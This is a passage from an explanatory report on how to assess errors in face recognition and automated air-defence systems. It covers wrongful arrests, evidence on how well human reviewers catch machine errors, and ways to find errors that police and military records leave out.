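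The Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy that search results were only leads and that officers must make their own "identity determination". Dillon's lawyers point out that the policy did not explain what would count as one. An officer could read it and sincerely believe a lineup was enough.

The useful records of the arrest are the deputy's body camera video, the booking and release times, and the prosecutors' reason for dropping the charge. The video shows Dillon's wife telling the deputy that her husband had never been there. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to raise bail.

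The police agencies involved disagree about where the process failed:

- The Jacksonville Beach police have said that the decision on a warrant belongs solely to the prosecutors. They later declined to comment on their lawyer's advice, according to Jacksonville Today (2026).
- The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that he would probably throw an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. His own office had run the search.
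- The Pinellas sheriff's office told Good Morning America that its training makes clear that results are "never 'matches'". In WUSF's *An AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026), it placed the liability solely on the officer who decided that there was probable cause.

The police have also denied that the search was the only reason for the arrest. In 2025 Biometric Update reported that two witnesses had picked Dillon's photograph, but the complaint describes only one. The case file should show how many there were, though if a second witness chose from the same six photographs, that choice would add little evidence.

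### Other cases, by the step that failed

The table lists what the police reportedly relied on after the face match, and the check that most clearly failed. Most of the accounts come from the people who were arrested or their lawyers.

| Person and place | What followed the face match | Check that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | Photo lineup | An independent witness |
| Kimberlee Williams, Maryland, 2021 | Detectives compared the photographs themselves | Finding out who ran the search |
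| Jason Killinger, Reno, 2023 | Police came to the casino | Accepting proof of identity |
| Angela Lipps, Fargo, 2025 | Arrest warrant | Establishing whether she was in the state |
| Jalil Richardson, Jacksonville, 2026 | Photo lineups with two witnesses | Checking for an alibi |

Robert Williams's case is the closest to Dillon's. The security contractor who picked him from the lineup had only watched the shop's video, so her identification relied on the same footage as the face search. He spent about thirty hours in custody and later won a $300,000 settlement from the city.

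In the case of Kimberlee Williams, the police did not know where the match came from. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, describe how a bank investigator emailed a suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told one county's police that face recognition was involved, but told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized". That message also mentioned the first county's investigation, so the detectives who received it could have asked police there how they had identified her. Yu and Wessler add that Maryland police hid their reliance on the face search from the court when they applied for a warrant. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

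The Reno arrest involved no lineup. According to *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash*, a post on the lawyer's blog The Civil Rights Lawyer, a camera system at the Peppermill Casino flagged a customer as a trespasser, and the officers who arrived believed the software over his government identity card. An identity card can be forged, but it is easy to check against official records. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, notes that the suit also raises the issue of police reliance on a private security system. An investigator would therefore need the casino's logs as well as the police's.

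Lipps lived in Tennessee, where US Marshals arrested her in July 2025 on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. She spent six months in jail and is suing for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). The Fargo police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026). As with Dillon and Kimberlee Williams, simple questions about where she had been might have prevented the arrest.

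The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has the strongest defence in Richardson's case. A man had unknowingly bought a stolen car, and a search of the surveillance video returned Richardson, who lived in North Carolina, as an "85% match". The office says the buyer and his brother both spent about 30 minutes with the seller and picked Richardson from lineups. Two judges then found probable cause, the second after a hearing at which the buyer identified Richardson again, according to another Action News Jax report. Prosecutors dropped the case when Richardson's lawyer produced timesheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina.

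Both men were wrong, although half an hour face to face should make a witness much more reliable. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both chose from lineups that included a man the software had selected because he resembled the seller. In the invented calculation above, a second choice like the first raises the probability only from 25 to 31 per cent. The identification at the hearing adds even less, since the buyer had already seen Richardson's photograph. The San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man* reports that Richardson also said the other men in the lineup looked nothing like him.

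The office denies that the search was the deciding factor. Richardson's wife told Action News Jax that an officer gave the 85 per cent result as the reason for the charge.

A third Jacksonville case became public in September. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a 38-year-old man, identified only as Nick, whose police report remained on file although a judge had ordered its removal.

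### How many cases are known

The most widely used count of these wrongful arrests is the ACLU's, which stood at 14 in April 2026 and 15 in June. The ACLU campaigns against police use of face recognition and represents some of the people on its list, but it names them, so anyone can check the cases. Other published counts are lower. The Washington Post had counted eight by January 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025), and the Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine as of March 2026.

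The ACLU's documents name slightly different people. The July complaint names 15 if Lynch and Dillon are included, but it omits Killinger. Yu and Wessler's April list includes Killinger but omits Lynch. Counting Killinger but not Lynch, and adding Osorio and Nick, who are on neither list, gives at least 17 known cases by early December 2026.

That number is a minimum partly because cases take a long time to surface. The July complaint gives the dates of arrest and first public report for 13 people. The median delay between them was eight months, but it was more than three years for Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis and nearly five for Kimberlee Williams. The counts for 2025 and 2026 will therefore probably keep growing, so a low count for a recent year isn't evidence of improvement. Some defendants also never learn that police ran a face search.

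The list also over-represents people who could prove where they were. Richardson had timesheets, Osorio could show that he was not at the bank, and Kimberlee Williams had social media posts tagged with her location. An innocent person who was home alone at the time would have no such proof, and the case file would contain a face match and a confident witness.

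## Checking whether human review catches the errors

Police forces and armies often answer criticism of recognition errors by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. British police rely on a trained operator and then an investigating officer to check each face match. The New York police department's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), presents the technology as a tool for use with "human analysis and additional investigation". When the British government published the unequal error rates of its police software in December 2025, it wrote that police were confident that training and working practices protected the public from the bias.

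These statements describe a procedure, but assessors also need its catch rate, the share of the software's errors that reviewers reject. They cannot calculate this rate from case files. Wrongful arrests show that reviewers sometimes accept a wrong match, but police seldom count the wrong matches that reviewers rejected.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure the catch rate by adding errors it already knows about to the reviewers' ordinary work. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software adds images of guns and bombs to X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A police force could test its face reviewers in a similar way:

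1. Recruit volunteers who have no photograph in the gallery, and search for them using pictures from ordinary street cameras. Anyone the software returns is a wrong match, and the set will include the lookalikes that real searches produce.
2. Run the same kind of search for volunteers who are in the gallery, so that the test also contains matches known to be right.
3. Put all the results in the normal queue, with the usual scores and paperwork, and don't tell the reviewers which ones are tests.
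4. Record each decision, and stop any accepted test match before an officer acts on it.
5. Report the share of wrong matches that reviewers rejected and the share of right matches that they rejected.

Evaluating human review requires measuring how often reviewers reject wrong matches and how often they reject right ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. A reviewer who rejects 80 of 100 wrong matches and 10 of 100 right ones is doing useful work, while one who rejects 80 of each does no better than chance.

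If reviewers reject 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 71 to 87 per cent. The force would need several hundred planted errors, spread over many reviewers, to compare catch rates between ethnic groups.

The planted errors also have to be about as rare as real ones. In *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected* (2014), Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger showed people pairs of face photographs taken about a year and a half apart. People missed a larger share of the mismatches when only 10 per cent of the pairs were mismatched than when half were. Letting them correct their answers did not remove the effect. A test in which half the matches are wrong will therefore probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in real use.

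Missile crews can take the same test in a simulator. The trainer adds a friendly aircraft that the computer has labelled as a missile, and counts how many crews fire. Before the Iraq war, the Army had assumed that crews would catch such errors. Afterwards, the Defense Science Board recommended training on scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", which would allow this kind of count.

### The Patriot Vigilance project

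The Army Research Laboratory's Patriot Vigilance project began because Major General Michael Vane, then in command at Fort Bliss, wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where the 2003 shootdowns were almost inevitable. Vane worried about what he saw as operators' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". In the summer and autumn of 2004, project staff read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

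Hawley describes a chain of causes that started with Patriot's design. Engineers automated most of the work and left the crew the tasks the computer couldn't do. Nobody paid much attention to what those tasks were, whether people could reasonably do them, or how to train for them. Operational tests then showed that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix this, and the information did not reach the crews' training or procedures, so crews went on believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

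Training made the problem worse. An Army board criticised it for teaching "rote drills" instead of high-level judgement. Crews practised air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, and their evaluations tested the same routines, so a crew could pass without ever questioning a label. The branch also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

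Hawley calls the result automation bias, meaning unwarranted reliance on a machine. It led operators to monitor the system poorly and accept its recommendations. But Hawley puts little blame on them, because they did what the Army had trained them to do. The decision to fire on the Tornado was in line with that training.

The project found that the Army knew Patriot's classification was unreliable and assumed operators would compensate, but "this assumption was never verified empirically during testing". Test planners treated soldiers' performance as a support matter, separate from the system's performance, and assessed it mostly through questionnaires. Operators new to a system often cannot report its problems, because they "don't know what they don't know". When the war began, nobody had measured how often Patriot's operators caught its classification errors.

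A later operational test of new Patriot software put crews and computer through realistic engagements. Shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them were "still all-too-frequent", although Hawley gives no count. The crews had not met their training objectives before the test, so the result doesn't show how much of the problem came from the software and how much from the crews' review.

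The causal account comes from documents and interviews gathered after everyone knew the outcome, and such accounts tend to make events look more inevitable than they were. The finding about testing is firmer because the project's staff reviewed about 20 years of assessments and test reports and found no discussion of whether crews could supervise the automation effectively.

### How well people compare faces

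Psychologists have tested face reviewers much more thoroughly than the Army tested missile crews. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed somebody else. They did no better than students, and experienced officers did no better than new ones.

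White and colleagues tested a task closer to a police search in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Software compared a photograph with a large passport database and returned a short list of the most similar faces, and a person decided whether the person in the photograph was among them. Students got more than half of these decisions wrong for adult faces and more than 60 per cent wrong for children. Passport officers who used the system every day performed no better than students. A small group of specialist examiners, with much more training and experience, were 20 percentage points more accurate.

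Candidate lists are harder for reviewers than single comparisons because the software has already removed the faces that are easy to reject. A person who is good at telling strangers apart may still do badly on a list of the eight people in a database who look most like the person in the search image.

*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), by Jonathon Phillips of NIST and colleagues, reports the best results, from a test of 184 people on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. Each person's score was the chance of rating a matching pair as more alike than a non-matching one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The median was 0.93 for forensic examiners, 0.87 for reviewers trained to make quicker comparisons and 0.68 for students. The examiners could use their usual tools and had months to finish. The reliability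 of a check by a trained person can therefore vary widely with the training and the time available.

### How the software's answer changes the reviewer's

In all these face tests, people judged pairs of photographs without being told what a computer had decided, but police reviewers normally know. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin examined the effect of knowing an earlier decision. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were, and showed some of them a label saying that a computer or another person had already judged the pair to be the same or different.

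The label moved the volunteers' ratings by a full step on the scale. It changed how much similarity they needed before accepting a match, but did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. The effect resembles lowering the software's threshold. A reviewer who receives only candidates the software has marked as matches is likely to accept more of them, both correct and incorrect. The volunteers trusted computers more than people, yet labels from the two sources influenced them equally, so a colleague's opinion can bias a reviewer as much as the software's result.

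Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock tested whether people could correct a good algorithm in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2023). Across five experiments, people did better with the help of software that was more than 90 per cent accurate than they did alone. But even with that help they never matched the accuracy of the software by itself, because they failed to correct many of its errors and overruled many of its correct answers. This happened even when the researchers made the software fail only on face pairs that more than 89 per cent of people get right unaided.

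Confidence scores can have a similar effect to labels. In a simulated search that Jeff Kukucka, a psychologist at Towson University, and colleagues published in 2025, 149 participants compared a suspect's face with three candidates. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates high, medium and low confidence scores. Participants tended to think the candidate with the high score looked most like the suspect. A score could similarly influence a detective who reads it before looking at the photographs.

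Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants identified military aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. The bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This gives reason to doubt that a short introductory course will cure over-reliance, although members of the public answering a survey do not represent missile crews well.

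The volunteers in these experiments risked nothing by being wrong, so real reviewers might take more care. An organisation can test its own reviewers by hiding the software's score and ranking from half of them in a planted-error test. If those reviewers reject 70 per cent of the errors and the others reject 50 per cent, showing the score and ranking lowers the rejection rate by 20 percentage points.

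### When reviewer and software fail on the same cases

A catch rate can be high overall and still be low for the errors that matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that software produces 100 wrong matches. Eighty are ordinary errors, in which the software perhaps matched the lighting or the pose, and the two people look plainly different when somebody compares them. The other 20 are lookalikes. A reviewer rejects 95 per cent of the ordinary errors but only 30 per cent of the lookalikes.

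| Checks | Ordinary errors left | Lookalikes left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Two reviewers | 0.2 | 9.8 | 10 |
| One reviewer and a check of where the person was | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

One reviewer catches 82 per cent of the errors. Lookalikes account for a fifth of the software's errors but more than three-quarters of those the reviewer misses. Witnesses are also most likely to agree with the software when the match is a lookalike, which is the lineup problem that contributed to Robert Dillon's arrest.

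In the table, one reviewer lets through 18 per cent of errors, and two let through ten errors in 100. Multiplying 18 per cent by 18 per cent would give only about three, but the second reviewer mostly sees lookalikes and finds them as hard as the first did. Even ten is optimistic, since it assumes that the second reviewer doesn't know what the first one decided.

Checking whether the matched person was near the crime rejects 80 per cent of wrong matches of both kinds, lookalikes and ordinary errors, because a lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to have been nearby. This check removes more errors overall than a second reviewer does, although the reviewer catches more of the ordinary errors.

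Better software makes human review look worse. If an upgrade cuts the ordinary errors from 80 to five but leaves the 20 lookalikes, the software's errors fall by 75 per cent. About 14 errors then get past one reviewer, down from 18, so the number reaching the public falls by only about a fifth. The reviewer's catch rate drops from 82 to 43 per cent with no change in skill. An old catch rate therefore doesn't show how well the same reviewers will do with a new algorithm.

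Human reviewers and software do not make all the same mistakes. Phillips and colleagues found that averaging the ratings of one examiner and the best algorithm was more accurate than averaging those of two examiners, which would be very unlikely if the examiner and the algorithm made the same mistakes. But people are generally worse at telling apart faces from ethnic groups other than their own, and some algorithms return more wrong matches for particular groups. Where both weaknesses affect the same people, review will be least effective for the people the software misidentifies most often.

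An organisation can plant wrong matches and sort them by similarity score to see whether reviewers are more likely to accept the ones the system scored highest. If reviewers reject 90 per cent of the wrong matches that barely passed the threshold but 30 per cent of those with the highest scores, the overall rejection rate mostly reflects the easy cases.

### What the police inspectorate found

The inspection of retrospective face recognition in November 2026 examined human review in daily use. HMICFRS, the inspectorate for police forces in England and Wales, inspected forces and the National Crime Agency at the government's request because of the bias in the Cognitec software. Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by a company that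 sells face comparison software. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 252,798 searches in 2024.

The 74 per cent depends on the software and its threshold, and reflects how much reviewers had to do rather than how well they did it. In about 215,600 searches, an operator had to decide whether the software had found the right person. If operators accepted a wrong person in 1 per cent of those searches, investigators would receive about 2,200 wrong leads in a year.

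The second check depends on investigators knowing that search results are not proof of identity, but the inspectors found that some mistook them for evidence. An investigator who thinks the operator has already proved the suspect's identity has no reason to look for anything that contradicts it.

Bot Mutiny reports that some investigators also "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries" before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a result and took inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces, and an operator who compares a candidate with a blurred face is unlikely to spot a lookalike.

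The share of errors that reviewers catch can't be calculated from these findings, because "some investigators" could mean a few or many, and forces did not always record their searches. Unless a force records the candidates and the reviewer's decision on each, it cannot even calculate how often its reviewers reject a candidate.

In 2025 HMICFRS urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update, so its criticism is harder to dismiss than a campaign group's. The UK's data protection regulator independently reached a similar view. Its audits found gaps in oversight, staff training, clarity of roles and record-keeping, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

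In December 2025 the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members are the elected officials who oversee police forces, said it had no evidence of harm in any individual case from the Cognitec bias, but that this was "more by luck than design" (APCC, 2025).

Scottish figures are better evidence that operators do not simply rubber-stamp the system's suggestions. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and partner bodies counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 retrospective searches (2 per cent), 57 from the Police National Database and 24 from a separate national database of child abuse images. If Scottish searches returned a possible match as often as those in the HMICFRS figures, operators would have accepted somebody in only about one in 37 of the searches that gave them a choice. The comparison is rough, because the two counts come from different periods and cover different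 mixes of searches. The figures also do not show how many of the 81 were wrong or how many correct matches the operators discarded.

### Reviews that did not happen

According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), which relays reporting by the news site Patch, New York's police ran roughly 26,000 face recognition analyses in 2025. Nearly 8,700 of them, about a third, went ahead without a supervisor's review, which was one of the promised human checks. The city's Department of Investigation made 17 recommendations.

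Investigators had also used public photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for a suspect's face, against department policy. A reviewer can't correct such a search, because carefully comparing a candidate's photograph with the celebrity's only confirms that the software found a similar face. The reviewer never gets to check whether the celebrity resembles the suspect.

Trevis Williams's arrest in April 2025 shows how checking other information might have caught an error. Police had used face recognition while investigating a case of public lewdness in Manhattan. Williams, who is 6 feet 2 inches tall, told The Chief (*NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*) that the man police wanted was 5 feet 6. A close-up of a face doesn't reliably show height, so the description was independent of the match, and an eight-inch difference is hard to explain away.

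### Where review works

Human review has prevented a good deal of harm where reviewers could get information that the software lacked. London's early live trials give a rough measure. Officers rejected 16 matches on sight, and even if they were right every time, looking at the faces caught only 16 of 30 errors. Officers caught the other 14 only after stopping people and establishing who they were, which prevented wrongful arrests but not the stops.

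Reviewers also contribute more when they judge before seeing the software's answer. This may be why combining examiners with an algorithm helped in Phillips's test, where each had made a separate judgement, while Carragher and Hancock's volunteers, who saw the algorithm's decision first, did worse than the algorithm alone. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks and participants also differed. A police force could adopt this order at almost no cost by having the operator write down a judgement on each candidate before the screen shows any scores.

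The time available limits how well reviewers can catch errors. Examiners in the best-performing group had months, while a detective usually has days. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado shootdown at under 10 seconds, far less than the British inquiry's estimate. If an operator's procedure allows 10 seconds, a planted-error test should allow 10 seconds too.

A reviewer also has to be free to refuse. Hawley considers a system to be under effective human control only if soldiers make the final decisions, which excludes "uncritical acquiescence" to the computer's recommendations. Patriot crews could legally hold their fire in 2003, but their training taught them to engage early. An assessor can check whether reviewers are free to refuse in practice by asking how many times they refused in the past year, what happened next, and whether anyone overruled them or reran the search with a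 different photograph.

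## Finding errors that the public record leaves out

Inquiries, case files and reviewers' decisions contain only the errors that somebody wrote down, and the public sees only what agencies release. An error may be missing from the public record because nobody recorded it, because an agency keeps the record secret for a reason it is willing to give, or because somebody hid it.

How an assessor can investigate a missing error depends on why it is missing. If nobody recorded the error, a freedom of information request won't uncover it, so the assessor has to find the event in some other record. If the agency has a legitimate reason for secrecy, it may still release some information, such as a count of errors without the technical details. To prove that somebody hid an error, the assessor needs evidence that they knew about it and misled others. Silence isn't enough, because people often don't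 pass information on when nobody is responsible for doing so.

| How the error drops out of view | Documented case | Likely explanation | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find it, but users never hear | Patriot's wrong labels before 2003 | Neglect | Test reports, compared with later training manuals |
| An agency withholds findings | The Defense Science Board's Patriot report and the *Gettysburg* investigation | Secrecy with a reason | Unclassified papers by people who read the secret version |
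| Officials do not tell the regulator | Bias in the Police National Database software | Unclear | Dated test results and minutes of meetings with the regulator |
| Police announce a good result before the evidence | Live cameras in Croydon | Delay | The full evaluation |
| Police leave the face search out of the case file | Several US police departments | Sometimes a deliberate policy | The software's own search log |
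| Staff skip a required check | New York, 2025 | Weak oversight | An audit of approvals |
| Officials deny using a system | New York police and Clearview AI | Possibly concealment | Emails and the vendor's records |

### Test results that never reached the crews

The Patriot crews that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 trusted the computer's labels, although operational tests had already shown that some were wrong. Hawley reviewed the Army's old assessments to learn how the warning got lost and found that a cover-up was not the cause.

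The air defence branch went along with the developers' lack of urgency about classification errors partly because Patriot seemed to have done very well against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Auditors later found that the evidence could not support the reported success rate, which had helped to hide a real fault.

Specialists in the Army's MANPRINT programme, which checks whether soldiers can operate new equipment, also missed a chance to raise the alarm. They had early test results that hinted at the later problems, but the usual response was to call each one an isolated training issue that units could fix later, and mostly nobody did. Hawley, a member of the MANPRINT community, admits that it "did not raise a red flag", and adds that the contractor, the Army's buyers and its testers also overlooked or played down the problems. Hawley's criticism of a profession he belongs to is credible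 evidence of neglect there, but he may not know what people at the contractor knew.

Hawley also leaves open whether nobody told the units about the fault, or somebody did and little happened. Comparing each test report with the next training manual would help settle this. If the fault is in the report but not in the manual, the Army did not put the warning where crews would learn it.

When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, its evaluation centre concluded that the software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard did. The request to release that software still included the usual "all is well with the system" comments and mostly ignored the training problems. Someone who read only the request would think the test had gone well.

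Money may explain some of the neglect. According to the Arms Control Wonk blog post *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board wrote that the problem behind the friendly fire incidents was "not exactly a surprise". The post also relays a suggestion from Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, that identification friend or foe (IFF) had never had the status of the big-ticket weapons programmes. A fault in a low-status system can therefore appear in repeated tests without anyone making it a priority.

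### Secret reports and blacked-out names

The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is secret, presumably because describing which flight paths confuse the computer would help an enemy disguise a missile. That is a good reason to withhold the classification criteria, but a much weaker one to withhold totals, such as how many friendly aircraft Patriot mislabelled in a war that ended long ago. An assessor is therefore more likely to succeed by asking only for counts.

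Arms Control Wonk reported that the trade publication Inside Defense had posted the report's full text, but Hawley writes that only a summary is public. Both could be right if Inside Defense posted the unclassified version, so it is worth checking which document an article means by "the report".

Unclassified papers also sometimes quote classified documents legitimately. Hawley's paper quotes phrases from the classified boards of inquiry, so papers by people who had access are worth searching when the originals are unavailable. Families can be another source. A reader told Arms Control Wonk that the father of Nathan White, the Navy pilot killed by a Patriot battery, kept a web page with a copy of the accident report.

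The US Navy's report on the cruiser *Gettysburg*, which shot down an American F/A-18 in 2024, is public, but the Navy blacked out the names of those responsible and any punishments. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action against all the operators involved and that senior commanders had reviewed that action, adding, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world". The officer's argument concerned personnel matters, not security. TWZ could still identify the captain because the Navy had replaced the ship's commander a little over a month after the shootdown.

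The redacted punishments matter more than the redacted names. The published findings criticise people at several levels, but only the punishments would show how the Navy divided the blame among them. The Navy made the same redactions in its other three investigations of the *Truman* group's deployment, so outsiders can't compare the cases either.

Sailors on *Gettysburg* had seen the IFF faults before the shootdown but did not properly report them up the chain of command, according to TWZ. The faults became public because the ship then fired on two friendly aircraft. Other ships had the same software problem, and no public document records how often their screens failed to show a friendly aircraft as friendly. Their maintenance logs would be the place to look for these failures.

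### What the regulator did not know

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned in late November 2025 that the face search software on the Police National Database was biased. The National Physical Laboratory's results, published on 5 December, showed far higher false positive rates for Black and Asian people. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier "despite regular engagement with the Home Office and police bodies". The ICO asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

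The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said that people had known of the failures "for some time" without telling the affected communities or leading organisations in the field.

Neither statement says who knew what, or when, so the case still has more than one possible explanation. If officials had the results but left them out when they answered the regulator's questions about accuracy, they misled it. If the regulator never asked and no rule required officials to volunteer the results, their silence was a failure to pass on information. The date the laboratory delivered its findings and the minutes of later meetings would help to show which happened.

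In the Home Office's favour, it published the laboratory's report, and the regulator acknowledged that measures to deal with the bias were under way. Police confidence in human review may also be why the bias did not seem urgent.

The commissioners had no evidence of harm in any individual case, but their statement does not mention any search for it. A proper search would take the candidates that operators accepted, sort them by ethnic group, and count how many in each group were the wrong person.

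### A result without its evaluation

The Metropolitan Police announced that its fixed cameras in Croydon had raised "just one false alert". By 19 November 2026, however, it had not published the evaluation or the annual report that it had told Statewatch would cover the project.

This looks like delay rather than concealment, because the limited information in the force's table of deployments is consistent with the claim. But the table can't replace the evaluation. Staff monitored the Croydon cameras remotely while officers waited in the street to make the stops. If a person walked away before an officer arrived, nobody could check the alert. The evaluation should include the number of alerts that ended this way and how the force classified them.

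Even if the number is right, announcing it months before anybody could examine it matters, because ministers were preparing a law on police face recognition and "one false alert" could influence the debate in the meantime. Early statements can also be true but incomplete. The first official account of the 2026 shootdowns over Kuwait didn't mention that a fighter might have fired the missiles.

The British government plans a public register of the AI that police forces use and the steps they have taken to check its reliability. Statewatch found no further details about it. A register would help with cases like Croydon if it included the dated evaluations themselves, not just a statement that they exist.

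### Face searches missing from the case file

In the United States, a defendant may never learn that the case began with a face search. The Washington Post examined records of more than 1,000 investigations from police departments in 15 states and reported in 2024 that police routinely failed to tell the people they arrested about the searches. Some officers wrote that they had identified a suspect by investigative means, or credited a witness. Police in Coral Springs, Florida, told officers not to mention face searches in written reports, and a senior officer there said that state law exempts investigative techniques from disclosure.

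Police usually justify the omission by citing the rule that a match is only a lead. On this view, a face search is like an anonymous tip, and the evidence officers gather afterwards is what counts in court. New York's police have said they never arrest anyone solely on a match (New York Amsterdam News, 2025).

The argument would be sound if the later evidence were independent of the search, but often it isn't. The same newspaper reports that the victim in Trevis Williams's case picked him from a set of photographs, despite the difference in height. The police could accurately say that a witness had identified Williams. A defence lawyer who knew only that would not know to argue that the witness had been shown a lookalike found by the software.

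Disclosure can also produce evidence of innocence, which US prosecutors have a constitutional duty to hand over. For example, the software's candidate list may include someone who looks more like the culprit and lived nearby. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, whom police had charged with robbery after a face search, was entitled to details of that search, including the software's error rates and the other candidates. The ruling is binding only in New Jersey, and it helps only defendants who know a search took place.

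The New York police department's statistics may omit some face searches. Department policy limits these searches to arrest and parole photographs unless an exception is approved. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer, alleges that the police bypassed this rule by using other city agencies and a unit within their Intelligence Division. Its letter to the city's inspector general describes cases in which the section that usually runs searches found no match and the intelligence unit then found one. The Society says the intelligence unit fails to document its searches.

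These allegations come from opposing lawyers in the cases. If they are right, they involve the searches most likely to go wrong. A failed search of the approved gallery suggests that the culprit may not be in it. Searching other collections adds many more innocent people who might resemble the culprit, and without a record nobody can count how many of the resulting matches were false.

### New York's 26,000 searches

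In November 2026, news outlets reported that New York's police had run some 26,000 face searches in a year, many without a required check. Their source was a report by the Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD, part of the city's Department of Investigation. According to The Chief, it came out on 17 November. The inspector general found that the police largely complied with the POST Act, a 2020 city law that requires them to publish how they use surveillance technology, but also found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The police said they were reviewing the report.

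Second-hand accounts disagree about which police unit the figures cover. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) attributes the 26,000 searches to the Facial Identification Section, which normally runs them for detectives, and the missing supervisor reviews, about a third, to the Intelligence Division. An earlier CaraComp page attributed all 26,000 searches to the Intelligence Division. The widely repeated figure of about 8,700 unreviewed searches is a third of 26,000, so somebody probably multiplied one unit's percentage by the other unit's total. In that case the right number is a third of the Intelligence Division's searches, but neither page gives that total. The inspector general's report is a better source for these numbers.

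The finding also contradicts what the police had told the public. In an interview carried by Good Morning America, Robert Boyce, a former chief of detectives, told ABC News that nobody could use the technology without a case number and a supervisor's approval. Boyce retired in 2018 and may have described the rule correctly as it applied to detectives, but it took an audit to find out how the technology was actually used.

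Audits of this kind have been hard to carry out. In 2022 the inspector general found that the face recognition policy gave only "minimal information" about how police used the technology, and could not audit the searches, according to Biometric Update's account of the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022). Outsiders have had to sue for records. Amnesty International's *USA* (2025) describes thousands of police records that the group and a New York privacy organisation obtained after a five-year lawsuit. Another dispute, over 125,000 surveillance records, had gone on so long by October 2026 that the police commissioner risked being held in contempt of court, according to Pinto's *The Fight to Release 125,000 NYPD Surveillance Records* (2026). Most software versions are useful for less than five years, so an error rate obtained this way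 will describe a system that the police have probably replaced.

The closest thing to deliberate concealment in the New York records concerns Clearview AI, a company that sells searches of photographs collected from the internet. Police officials said the department had no relationship with the company, "formally or informally". Biometric Update reports that emails from October 2018 to February 2020 later revealed a long and well-developed relationship. BuzzFeed News found that the department had made 11,000 Clearview searches, some in live investigations, and that many of the officers using the app were not on the face recognition team.

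The officials' statement was false, but the emails do not prove that the people who made it knew, since they may have been repeating what they were told. A total that covers only the official face recognition team would miss these searches and any wrong matches they produced. The vendor's records are a good check because a company that sells searches has a commercial reason to count them.

### Checking one record against another

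Assessors can often measure how much a record leaves out by comparing it with one made by somebody else or automatically by a machine. In street policing, for example, camera footage can show stops that officers did not report. *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor* (Lau, 2026) reports that a monitor in New York found almost 10,000 stops in one year that officers had not properly reported, apparently by checking camera footage.

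If face search software logs each search, an auditor can use the log to estimate how many searches police left out of case files. Suppose the auditor picks 300 logged searches at random and finds 240 of them in the files. Police left out 20 per cent of the sample, and the figure for all logged searches is probably between 15 and 25 per cent. The auditor can then check whether prosecutors told the defence about the 240. None of this requires judging who was guilty, so police and their critics should get the same answer.

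This method works only where one of the records is close to complete. No log shows which arrests were wrongful or which aircraft a computer mislabelled, so estimating the number of unseen errors requires a different method.

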